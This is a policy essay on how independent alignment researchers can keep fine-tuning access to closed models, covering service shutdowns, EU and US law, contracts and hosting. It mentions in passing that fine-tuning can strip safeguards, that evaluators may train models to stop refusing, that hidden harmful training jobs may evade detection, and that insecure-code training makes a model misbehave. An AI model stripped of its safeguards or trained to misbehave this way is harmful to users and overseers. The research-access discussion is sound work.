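Company announcements are not much help for long-range planning. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT but said there were no changes to the API "at this time". Less than nine months later, it announced their shutdown. One user in a discussion on the company's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, expected at least six months' notice for GPT-4.1, in line with OpenAI's policy, but customers got three. OpenAI warns that it may retire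 preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, though it gave users of GPT-4.5, which never left preview, three months.

### What else could end access sooner?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports tests in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and another model on both harmful and ordinary examples, and concludes that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an open one. Developers who offer fine-tuning therefore have to check training files, test the resulting models and monitor their use. These checks matter more as models become more capable, which is a good reason to expect developers to restrict who can fine-tune their best ones.

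Alignment researchers may also trigger the checks, since their work often involves training a model to misbehave. OpenAI holds participants in its research program to its ordinary usage policies and tells safety researchers to appeal through its help center if it has wrongly suspended their accounts. One researcher can therefore lose access while the program continues for everyone else.

Developers also worry about losing trade secrets. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. The alleged extraction used exchanges with the model, not a research program, so it gives Anthropic as much reason to police ordinary customers as to refuse fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may reveal more secrets, but there is little public evidence of how much.

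Embarrassment over research findings was probably not OpenAI's main reason for closing its fine-tuning service, because OpenAI kept the service open to newcomers for about 15 months after Betley and colleagues first published their alarming results for GPT-4o. Research can still embarrass the company that allows it. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* plausibly argues that developers don't want headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things, and Meta's irritation with CrowdTangle's rankings is a close parallel.

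Low demand is a better explanation, because OpenAI said that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. Researchers who study AI models are a small part of its business, even of its academic business. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the offer is aimed at people using AI in mathematics and science. The offer does not include the weights or training data that many AI researchers have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

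These pressures make the third premise fairly convincing for fine-tuning services that anyone can buy. The costs grow with the models' abilities, while researchers bring in little money. The premise is less convincing for private arrangements with a few researchers, which cost less to supervise and don't depend on business demand.

### What could make access last longer?

Developers benefit from outside safety work. Anthropic says its earlier collaborations showed that supporting outside researchers can speed up progress on its own safety priorities. Its fellowship program provides funding and mentoring. The company reports that the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowships.

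But a developer can get much of this benefit without opening its own models to training. Anthropic told applicants to its 2026 fellows program that they would mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and public APIs. Anthropic lists subliminal learning, the effect behind the owl experiment, among its fellows' results, and Cloud and colleagues ran that experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Anthropic could therefore benefit from research access that a competitor provided. This weakens the case that developers will keep fine-tuning open out of self-interest, since each can hope that another will provide the access instead.

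#### Better tools for the developers' own staff

Developers may also build secure fine-tuning tools for their own employees, which would make it cheaper to admit outsiders. A commenter made this forecast under Cleo Nardo's July post on the forum LessWrong, *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026).

Redwood Research guesses that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do so by running their own programs on machines that can read the weights. Any of these researchers could steal the weights. A service like Tinker reduces this risk because researchers send it data and training instructions without handling the weights. The commenter expects developers to want such protection more as their models become more capable, they employ more people they trust less, and governments press them to improve security. A tool that is safe to give an untrustworthy employee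 would be much closer to safe for a university researcher.

This is plausible, and it directly addresses misuse and leaks. But Redwood also says it is unclear whether anyone can reliably detect a user who hides harmful training inside an innocent-looking job. The tools would also make access easier to provide without giving developers a reason to provide it. OpenAI already had a working fine-tuning service for outsiders and closed it anyway. The commenter said that outside access might not follow. The tools would be useful to researchers if they arrive, but a thesis that depends on them would be risky.

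#### A smaller group of users

A developer can check a few dozen known researchers much more easily than thousands of anonymous customers. The commenter thinks a developer could admit outside users without adding much risk if they numbered about a fifth of the employees with access. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* similarly argues that a developer can share limited access with a moderate number of people and keep control of its model.

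Being well known doesn't guarantee access, however. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. If a government institute can lose early access from one model to the next, a university group can too.

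Private access also discourages complaints. In the discussion of Nardo's post, some people suggested that METR should keep quiet about any special access it has, so that other organizations don't pester developers for the same thing. Others replied that an evaluator has to be able to say publicly when it cannot do its job. The second group has the better argument, because OpenAI restored Codex after public criticism, and outsiders cannot protest the loss of access they did not know about.

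A small program is still the most promising kind of voluntary fine-tuning access, because the developer can control the risk without needing many customers. Such a program would protect a long study only if the developer also kept the model running.

### Can researchers use open-weight models instead?

Much alignment research can be done on open-weight models instead, so losing closed-model fine-tuning is less serious than losing CrowdTangle, which researchers could not replace by downloading a substitute for Facebook. A researcher who wants to know whether training on a narrow task can change a model's wider behavior can download an open-weight model, train it repeatedly and keep every version. Researchers who examine the calculations inside a model are usually better off with open weights than with a fine-tuning API, since most APIs don't provide access to those calculations.

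Anthropic's fellowship is encouraging evidence that plenty of useful questions don't require a closed model. The fellows relied mainly on open models and public APIs, and Anthropic says that over 80% of those in earlier cohorts produced papers. Fellows presumably chose projects that suited the tools they had, so their success doesn't show that open models are enough for every question.

Researchers cannot use open-weight models to determine what a particular closed model would do, because the same training can affect different models very differently, as training on insecure code did. They also cannot test whether a developer's own checks would catch a harmful training file, because a downloaded model comes without the company's monitoring system. Open-weight models also don't let them measure whether each new commercial model is harder to corrupt than the one before it.

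People disagree about how much fine-tuning matters partly because they want access for different purposes. Nardo ranks it last among five possible gaps between employees' access and outsiders', because the post is mainly about using AI to do research faster. Someone who wants help writing code can use the best model without fine-tuning it. The commenter who predicted better internal tools pointed out that fine-tuning matters much more to someone studying the model itself.

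Developers also release open weights voluntarily. A developer can stop releasing new ones, and researchers would then have to study aging models. But it cannot take back copies that researchers have already saved, so it cannot interrupt a study that uses them.

### What follows for a research plan?

The evidence suggests that researchers should not assume access will continue, but it does not show that every voluntary program will close, because the best-known cases are a biased sample and nobody has a reliable closure rate. Temporary programs still have value. Evans's team reported results for GPT-4.1 within days of its release, and those results will remain useful after the model is no longer available.

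How much the unknown closure rate matters depends on the length of the project. The table shows the chance that a program stays open for the whole project, given three invented yearly risks of closure.

| Project length | 5% yearly risk | 10% yearly risk | 30% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 3 years | 86% | 73% | 34% |
| 10 years | 60% | 35% | 3% |

A team planning three months of work can go ahead without knowing which column is right. A ten-year study is a poor bet even at 10%. These figures cover only the program's survival, so the chance of keeping access to one particular model for the whole period is lower.

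#### A short replication

Suppose a team wants to spend three months repeating the insecure-code experiment on a closed model that it can still train. It should use that model, since experiments on another would not answer its question. Six months' notice of a shutdown would be more than enough time, and the three months that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o would be just enough.

The team should do all its training first, including the repeat runs and the secure-code comparison, because a developer may stop accepting training jobs before it shuts the model down. It should then question the original and fine-tuned models during the same period and save every answer, along with the training files and settings. Other researchers can reanalyze those answers after the model is shut down. If the team also ran the experiment on an open-weight model, others could repeat that version.

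#### A three-year doctoral project

A student who began work on GPT-5 when it came out would lose it after 16 months, less than halfway through a three-year project. If later models lasted equally long, the student would need three models in succession to finish. At each switch, the student would have to run the same tests on the old and new models while both were available. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether a changed result came from the experiment or from the new model.

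Even that plan assumes that the developer allows fine-tuning on each replacement, and OpenAI's public service stopped allowing it for models released after those of April 2025. The student should therefore base the thesis's main argument on open-weight models and use closed ones for experiments that take a few months each. If one of those experiments becomes impossible, the student loses a chapter but can still finish the thesis.

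Fellowships could support such a chapter. Anthropic's 2026 fellowships last four months. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a pilot for outside researchers, runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Neither is long enough for a whole doctorate. OpenAI's public fine-tuning service also stops taking jobs a month before its fellowship ends, so a fellow without another arrangement would have to finish training by January 6.

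#### A long-term monitoring study

A team that tests every new generation of models for ten years needs to fine-tune each one. Losing an old model matters less if the team has already measured it and saved the results. If the team had relied on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, its series would have ended with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while OpenAI went on to sell GPT-5 and its successors.

Researchers cannot fill that gap once the models are gone, just as Indiana University's observatory could not recover the monthly Facebook measurements it missed. A monitoring team should therefore not make voluntary fine-tuning the core of its study. It can base the main series on prompting, since developers have a strong commercial reason to keep selling that access, and run a parallel series in which it fine-tunes saved open-weight models. When a developer allows fine-tuning, the team can add those results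 as a separate series.

Prompting won't measure the same thing as fine-tuning, and its results can also shift over time. The team would have to record the exact model version, the date and any blocked requests, because a change like Fable's new classifier could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's own behavior.

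## Could existing or proposed laws require fine-tuning access?

No law in force appears to require an AI developer to let independent researchers fine-tune a closed model. Two EU laws each provide part of what researchers would need. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act (DSA) will let researchers who choose their own questions request data about ChatGPT, but it probably won't let them fine-tune its model. The AI Act lets the European Commission obtain a model's weights, but only for its own staff and the experts it appoints.

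| Law or code | Who gets access | What they can get | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Researchers without commercial ties | Whatever ChatGPT displays publicly | No |
| DSA, non-public data | Vetted researchers | Data about risks in the EU | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Documents, the model and its weights | Yes, if the Commission wants it |
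| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom developers choose | The model, sometimes with few safeguards | Possible, but no right to it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Safety documents and incident reports | No |

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Until then, only Google Search and Bing were in that category. OpenAI has four months from the formal notice to meet the extra duties, which include giving researchers data, and *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. Around the same time, on January 6, OpenAI will stop accepting jobs on the fine-tuning service that alignment researchers relied on.

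The designation looks secure because OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold. The Commission can withdraw a designation if the service shrinks, as it did with the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025. Stripchat's extra duties ended four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

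It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, conclude that the new duties apply to the search function. The chat function often answers without searching the web, and the Commission has not designated it separately. The Commission has designated only part of a service before, when it covered Snapchat's social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one.

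Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had gone further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it is offline, because it meets the same need for information by drawing on what the model learned in training.

Alignment researchers would need an even broader reading of the law. OpenAI sold fine-tuning through its API for developers, a separate product from ChatGPT. Even if the DSA covers all of ChatGPT, a researcher would have to show that the API, or at least the model behind both products, is a related system too.

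#### What researchers could request

The right to public data may not give researchers much material from ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for defining public data broadly, as anything a platform itself displays to the public. That would cover a great deal of material on a social network, but ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, and other people normally can't see it. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that the public can search for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions. Users can also share conversations by link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of them.

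Non-public data should be more useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest studying how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, which could affect how many readers find news sites. They write that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries in this way. But Weller said 12 days later that regulators had not approved anyone for vetted access, so AlgorithmWatch had probably only applied for it.

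A team could also ask OpenAI for a log of changes to its moderation systems, since the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) includes such logs among its examples. Anyone testing the same model over several years could use the log to check whether an answer changed because of a new filter or because of the model itself.

#### Why a right to data is not plainly a right to train

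Article 40 of the DSA requires a company to give access to data. The examples in the delegated regulation are things a company would already have, such as users' engagement histories or the prices of advertisements, but a fine-tuned model does not exist until someone trains it. Under the regulation, "non-existence of the requested data" is a possible reason for a company to seek changes to a request. OpenAI could give that reason if a team asked for a version of its model trained on insecure code.

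The team could reply that the weights do exist as a very large file of numbers, which makes them data in the ordinary sense, and that a regulator could let researchers train a copy inside a secure environment. The regulation also leaves room for new kinds of data, since its list of examples is meant to change over time. This argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky.

 

A regulator would still have to find the request necessary and proportionate for studying a risk that the covered service poses in the EU. The weights are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and a general question about how training changes models may not be enough to justify access to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine come closest to a legal opinion on fine-tuning access. They think the DSA allows scrutiny of how the model is designed and used, "from training data to output ranking", but they describe researchers'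 rights as rights to data and do not mention fine-tuning. Nobody can test whether the law covers it by requesting access to ChatGPT until OpenAI's duties begin.

Researchers could more realistically request the results of training that OpenAI has already done. If the company fine-tuned a version of its search model to test the safeguards, the results bear directly on whether those safeguards work. Researchers could learn from these experiments but could not run their own.

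### The AI Act gives the Commission much deeper access

The AI Act regulates AI models, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. A request for access must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing, according to the Commission's *Article 92*.

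The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, allows it to ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also set minimum speeds for the service and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

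The regulation does not mention fine-tuning. But anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can train it, so the Commission could almost certainly have a model fine-tuned if an evaluation required it. Access to the weights is deeper than any access OpenAI's customers had.

University teams cannot apply to use a model in this way for their own projects. They can respond to a call for experts, but the Commission decides which model to evaluate and why. It must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so a recent company grant could count against an academic. Appointed experts must also protect confidential information.

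Suppose the scientific panel suspects that a new model becomes dangerous when customers train it on bad code. The panel alerts the AI Office, which appoints experts to repeat the experiment by Betley and colleagues. With access to the weights, the experts could examine the model's internals as well as its answers, and might learn more than the original team did. But if they noticed an unrelated change in the model's behavior, they would have no right to spend another six months investigating it, and confidentiality rules might limit what they could publish.

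### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the commitments in the general-purpose AI Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also show compliance in other ways. A developer can therefore decline to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

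Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when a model has already been proven comparably safe, and when a signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to gradients, which are calculations of how each weight should change to improve a score.

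Elsewhere, the Code mentions fine-tuning as one way to find out what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists it alongside methods such as better prompts and extra tools. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon might first train it to stop refusing, since a criminal might do the same. That evaluator could reasonably argue that adequate access includes fine-tuning. But the developer's own staff can do this training, and the Code does not guarantee outsiders a service for it.

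Evaluators and independent researchers also do different jobs. An evaluator helps a developer or regulator decide whether a particular model is safe enough, often within weeks. A researcher may spend a year on a question like the one behind the owl experiment, and the answer may not affect any decision about a release. A law could therefore give evaluators excellent access without giving independent researchers any.

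The Code's signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and to publishing criteria for choosing among applicants. A university group could apply, but it would have to study systemic risk, and the developer would choose whom to admit.

### United States

The two best-known state laws on advanced AI do not give researchers access to models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer can meet that requirement by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

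SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If California funds it, academics could use it to train open-weight models, but it would not help them train closed ones.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials on request, which could include model weights. The government would get this access, as under the EU's AI Act. It is unclear whether any federal bill introduced in 2026 would extend access to independent researchers.

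Senators have previously proposed giving researchers a right to data from online platforms. Under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would have reviewed research projects, and platforms would have had to supply data to the approved ones. Neither version passed. A bill on AI models could copy that design, and NSF already hosts the shared website where researchers apply for access to federal statistical data.

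### What a fine-tuning mandate would have to specify

A law that required only "appropriate access for researchers" would leave developers to decide most of the important details. The census and platform records show which details a legislature would need to settle, and the rules below are examples of how it could settle them.

| Detail | Possible rule | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every closed model on sale that poses systemic risk under the AI Act | BLS could withdraw most of its datasets because Congress had not said which it must offer |
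| Training methods | Training on examples, on rewards and with the researcher's own loss function | Meta's Library let researchers view many posts that they could not download |
| How long versions last | Until each approved project ends, up to a fixed limit | Meta deletes researchers' working files every month |
| Price | No more than the cost of computing | Twitter's free access gave way to plans costing up to $210,000 a month |
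| Notice | At least 12 months, for training and for use | Twitter gave about a week |
| Appeal | An independent body that can order access, including after a suspension | BLS suspended approved projects without refusing anyone |
| Penalties | Daily fines, and a right for researchers to sue | X will have taken more than three years to comply with the DSA |
| Public funding | Protected money for reviewers and for researchers' computing costs | BLS blamed limited resources for shutting researchers out |

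The rule on how long developers must keep each version available needs care. If the period were three years from a model's release, a doctoral student who began a three-year project a year after the release would lose the model a year before finishing. Counting from the project's approval avoids this. It would cost developers some money, but they wouldn't have to keep old models running all the time. They could store the weights and load them for a few days each month, since most experiments aren't urgent.

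The notice rule has to cover training and use separately. OpenAI gave eight months' notice that training would end, but the last fine-tuned GPT-4o models will run for only eight days after training ends. A mandate could require a developer to keep fine-tuned models running for at least a year after it stops accepting training jobs.

The law would also need a deadline for decisions. Under the DSA's limit of 80 working days, a team that applied on the day of GPT-5's release could have waited nearly a quarter of the model's life for an answer.

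### Objections to a mandate

A law could require fine-tuning access without requiring developers to give researchers their models' weights, since OpenAI's service never gave them out. This matters because developers can fairly object that wider access makes theft of their weights more likely. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* recommends a similar approach for platform data, in which researchers send their code to the company's data and the system logs their queries and checks the output. OpenMined makes tools for this, so it has an interest in the idea, but the US census centers have long worked in a similar way.

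Misuse is harder to prevent, because someone who trains away a model's safeguards can do harm with its answers alone. Redwood Research's doubts about detecting harmful training jobs apply here too. A law could limit access to vetted people, keep their fine-tuned models in a secure environment, and let a regulator exclude subjects such as biological weapons. Some risk would remain, so a legislature might reasonably delay outside training of the most capable models until the developer has released a successor. Researchers would find problems in the newest models later, but they would be guaranteed access to a model that had recently been among the best.

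The trade-secret objection is weaker, at least for fine-tuning through an API. Researchers mostly need to see how a model behaves after training, which reveals much less than its code or weights. A mandate could also follow the DSA's compromise and impose stricter conditions on access instead of allowing automatic refusal. A developer might still worry that a rival would pose as a researcher and copy the model's abilities from its answers. Limiting the number of exchanges would help, because the copying that Anthropic alleged against Alibaba involved thousands of times as many exchanges as the owl experiment had training examples.

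The law firm Hogan Lovells reports industry complaints that researcher access under the DSA faces substantial operational hurdles, including uncertainty about what counts as a systemic risk. A law requiring access to AI models would have the same problem if it used that term without explaining it. This is a good reason to write the law more precisely, though precise rules go out of date sooner.

Under the DSA, researchers waited 35 months before they could apply for non-public data, long enough for two successive models with GPT-5's lifespan to be released and retired. A law could require that researchers be able to train a current model and study how it changes, and leave the technical details to a regulator. It would also need a temporary rule for the years before the regulator sets those details, such as requiring developers to offer researchers at least the training methods they had most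 recently sold to customers.

Even a well-written mandate might produce poor access. A developer could offer only its smallest model, or a service so slow that a three-month study took a year. X and TikTok have already formally offered access that researchers struggle to use. The Commission's rules for its own evaluations forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation" and let the Commission set minimum speeds. Researchers would need the same protection, and someone to check that developers provide it. Each year, an auditor could run a known experiment through the service, such as the insecure-code test, to confirm that an ordinary team could finish it.

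A weak mandate could also give companies an excuse to cut whatever they offer beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI will soon have little left to cut, so the risk is greater at Anthropic and Google, which were still selling fine-tuning to business customers in May 2026.

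## What would make a voluntary program harder to withdraw?

Without a law requiring access, researchers would gain most from a contract that obliges a developer to keep a named model running, and open to training, for a fixed term. Other arrangements mostly delay a withdrawal or make it more embarrassing for the developer.

In July 2026, Cleo Nardo warned on LessWrong of a growing gap between developers' staff and outside researchers. A day later, Nardo ranked ten ways to prevent it in a second post, which the forum's topic page, *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026), lists as *I can't think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access*. Nardo put persuading developers' employees first, then persuading policymakers and the public, then getting developers to adopt an access policy. Nardo wasn't confident in the order and thought none of the ten was great, "mostly because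 they don't seem sticky". Nardo considered owning computing power that developers want to rent the stickiest option, but ranked it seventh. It would cost a lot, and other people were already looking into it.

The second post had no replies by July 4, while the first had 22, so the ranking is one person's opinion. Senior employees at AI developers had told Nardo that outsiders should start by improving their own security, but Nardo ranked that sixth because it probably wouldn't have got anyone access to Anthropic's Mythos. Like the first post, the ranking is more about using AI for research than about studying AI.

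| Arrangement | What it binds | Who can enforce it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published access policy | The company's reputation | Critics and the company's own staff | The company openly rewrites it, or ignores it |
| Contract with a minimum term | The company, toward those who signed | Those who signed, in court | The term runs out or an exit clause applies |
| Promise to keep retired models | What the company does with old weights | Nobody outside the company | The company stores a model but lets nobody use it |
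| Hosting by another company | The host, toward its customers | Customers, under the host's terms | The host retires the model or loses its supply |
| Condition on public money | A developer that accepts the money | The funder | The developer declines, or the budget disappears |
| Group bargaining | Whatever the developer agrees to in exchange | The group, by withholding its side | The developer stops needing what the group offers |

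### A policy the company cannot change quietly

Under the access policy Nardo envisions, a developer could change its rules at any time but would have to disclose the change. Researchers could point to the line they want changed. The policy would also cover new models by default. At present, as Nardo understands it, an employee who wants to give outsiders special access has to negotiate each case separately.

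To rule out quiet changes to the program's terms, the company would have to publish dated versions of them and announce each change before it took effect. It could also let existing projects continue on the old terms, which would help a doctoral student much more than a list of changes.

OpenAI's policy on retiring models is a fair test of whether publishing a promise makes a company keep it. OpenAI gave the promised six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the promise was public, anyone could see that the notice was too short, but the shutdown date didn't change. If OpenAI had written the six months into its customers' contracts, those customers would at least have had grounds to sue.

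Nardo worries that a company writing a public policy will choose one that looks impartial, which may be worse for some groups than the informal favors they get now. People with friends at a developer would lose out, but everyone else would probably gain. An independent body could also choose the researchers, as Yale does for drug trial data, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends such a program for AI. This would prevent a developer from turning down its critics, but the developer could still leave the program, as Medtronic left Yale's project.

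### What Cursor's contract secured

Cursor is a coding tool that offers AI models from several developers. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in a deal that closed on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

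The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided, which was 76 days, ending on November 12. That date is exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract probably allowed 90 days and OpenAI spent the first two weeks deciding. If so, a slower decision would have given Cursor less notice.

The notice applied only to models Cursor already had. OpenAI said it would not supply future models, including Astra, which it was about to release. It is unclear whether the shutoff went ahead in November. Euronext reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue.

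Cursor's users could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own API keys, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Unlike a programmer who needs working code, a researcher studying how GPT models respond to training can't switch to Claude.

The law offered little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their assets within 30 days. The rules don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off, and nobody has ruled on whether they cover AI models sold through an API.

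#### The same terms for a research group

If a university group had fine-tuning access on Cursor's terms and received 76 days' notice, a three-month replication that had just begun would fall about two weeks short of the time it needed. The team could probably still save the main result by training immediately and asking fewer questions. A student with two years of thesis work left would lose access for nearly all of it, and a team that tests each new generation of models would miss the next one.

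The exit clause deserves as much attention as the notice period. A cautious developer might want the right to cancel access if a researcher changes jobs or a nonprofit accepts a grant from a rival developer.

A better research contract would name the model, promise that researchers can train and use it for a stated period, and list the few reasons for ending access early, such as serious misuse. It would also set in advance what the developer must pay for closing early, since a student would struggle to prove in court what an unfinished thesis was worth. That payment would be larger than what the developer would save by closing.

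Developers sign contracts with researchers, as Anthropic did for its usage-data pilot, but Anthropic has not promised a second round. A group that wants several years of access would have to negotiate for it separately, and most groups have little to offer in return.

### Promises to keep retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models used heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among its reasons. The promise is worth having because deleting weights would be irreversible, and it costs the company little.

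Researchers can't run experiments on weights in storage. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's promise to preserve weights as more than any other developer had done, but added that practical access to older models was still missing. Anthropic's explanation is that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

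Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it open to paying subscribers, and to others by request through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant requests liberally, but does not commit to doing the same for every model. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, so a model that mattered only to a few alignment teams would have a weaker case for staying available.

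Later retirements have been more ordinary. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

Occasional access would be much cheaper than constant access. If the cost depends on how many models are running at once, a developer could run 15 retired models for two days a month each for about the price of running one all month, plus the cost of setting up each model. Researchers could plan around this schedule, and a developer could promise it in a contract. The contract would also need to cover fine-tuned versions, which Anthropic's commitment does not mention.

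### When another company runs the model

Some fine-tuned OpenAI models are scheduled to remain available longer on Microsoft's cloud than from OpenAI itself. Microsoft has postponed the last day for running fine-tuned GPT-4o from March 31, 2027 to October 1, 2027, and existing customers can keep training the model until at least April 1, 2027. The table compares OpenAI's shutdown dates with those in a schedule that Microsoft published by June 2026.

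| Model | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, original | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | February 6, 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | April 1, 2027 | March 18, 2027 |

Until October 2027, a team on Microsoft's cloud can question a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, but the original model it needs for comparison was due to be retired there a year earlier. The team could use answers it had saved from the original, or question the original through OpenAI until January. It could also train a second copy on secure code, as Betley and colleagues did, and compare the two copies.

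A host can also refuse new users. Microsoft treats a subscription as an existing customer only if it has already run that exact version of the model. A new subscription doesn't qualify, even in the same organization, so a student who opens one could be refused while a colleague keeps using the model. Microsoft grants no extensions on request, and it can retire a model early over a security or compliance problem.

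Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model, which is more useful for planning than a promise of notice. It generally allows 18 months, but the June schedule gives GPT-5.5 only 12. A doctoral student can tell at launch that neither period is long enough for a thesis.

Hosting protects researchers only while the host still has access to the model. Similarly, Cursor users' access to OpenAI's models depended on a contract between the two companies that the users had never seen. A group that relies on a host should ask how long the host's rights to the model last and whether the developer can cancel them.

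### Conditions on public money

Funders could pay for more dependable access. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* advised the task force planning the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme to give researchers computing power. It recommended letting researchers spend their computing budgets on models offered through an API, and said the government should explore incentives for companies to provide such access.

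A research council could pay only developers that promise to keep fine-tuning open for the length of a grant. A government department buying AI for its own staff could add the same condition to a much larger contract. Either funder could stop paying if the developer broke the promise. Researchers would have to persuade the funder to act, unless the contract also gave them rights of their own.

The main weakness of grant conditions is the small amount of money involved. If 200 groups each spent $50,000 a year, the developer would receive $10 million, which it might consider too little to justify running and supervising a training service. Government purchasing offers more leverage, but officials choosing software for thousands of employees may not want to lose a good supplier for the sake of a few alignment labs. The money is also less secure than the law that authorizes it, as the National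 Center for Education Statistics found when the administration planned to spend less than half of the center's 2025 budget.

### Bargaining as a group

Individual groups are in a weak position because each depends on the developer's goodwill. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a commenter from METR wrote that METR was not very adversarial with developers day to day, and that there were things it could have asked for but didn't. That may be sensible for METR, which needs to keep working with developers, but it leaves smaller groups without a strong example to cite.

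Nardo suggests a dedicated organization that would negotiate for many groups at once. It would learn whom to approach at each developer, so small groups would not have to start from nothing. This seems useful for getting access, but to keep it, the organization would need to offer something the developer would miss if it withdrew access.

One possibility is for outside groups to ask for access in return for the safety techniques and tests they now give developers for free. Nardo likes a mild version, in which a group that collaborates with a developer pushes for access it can also use in its other projects. Nardo rightly dislikes keeping safety work secret to trade later. The developer might decline the trade, in which case nobody would benefit from the work, and the plan would fail if a few groups gave their work away anyway.

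Computing power gives researchers more leverage. Nardo imagines researchers renting their $1 billion data center to a developer only if the developer provides its best internal models. This would be a credible commitment in Williamson's sense, because a developer that withdrew access would lose computers it was relying on. Nardo advises researchers to own the machines outright, since a supplier might break a contract to provide them.

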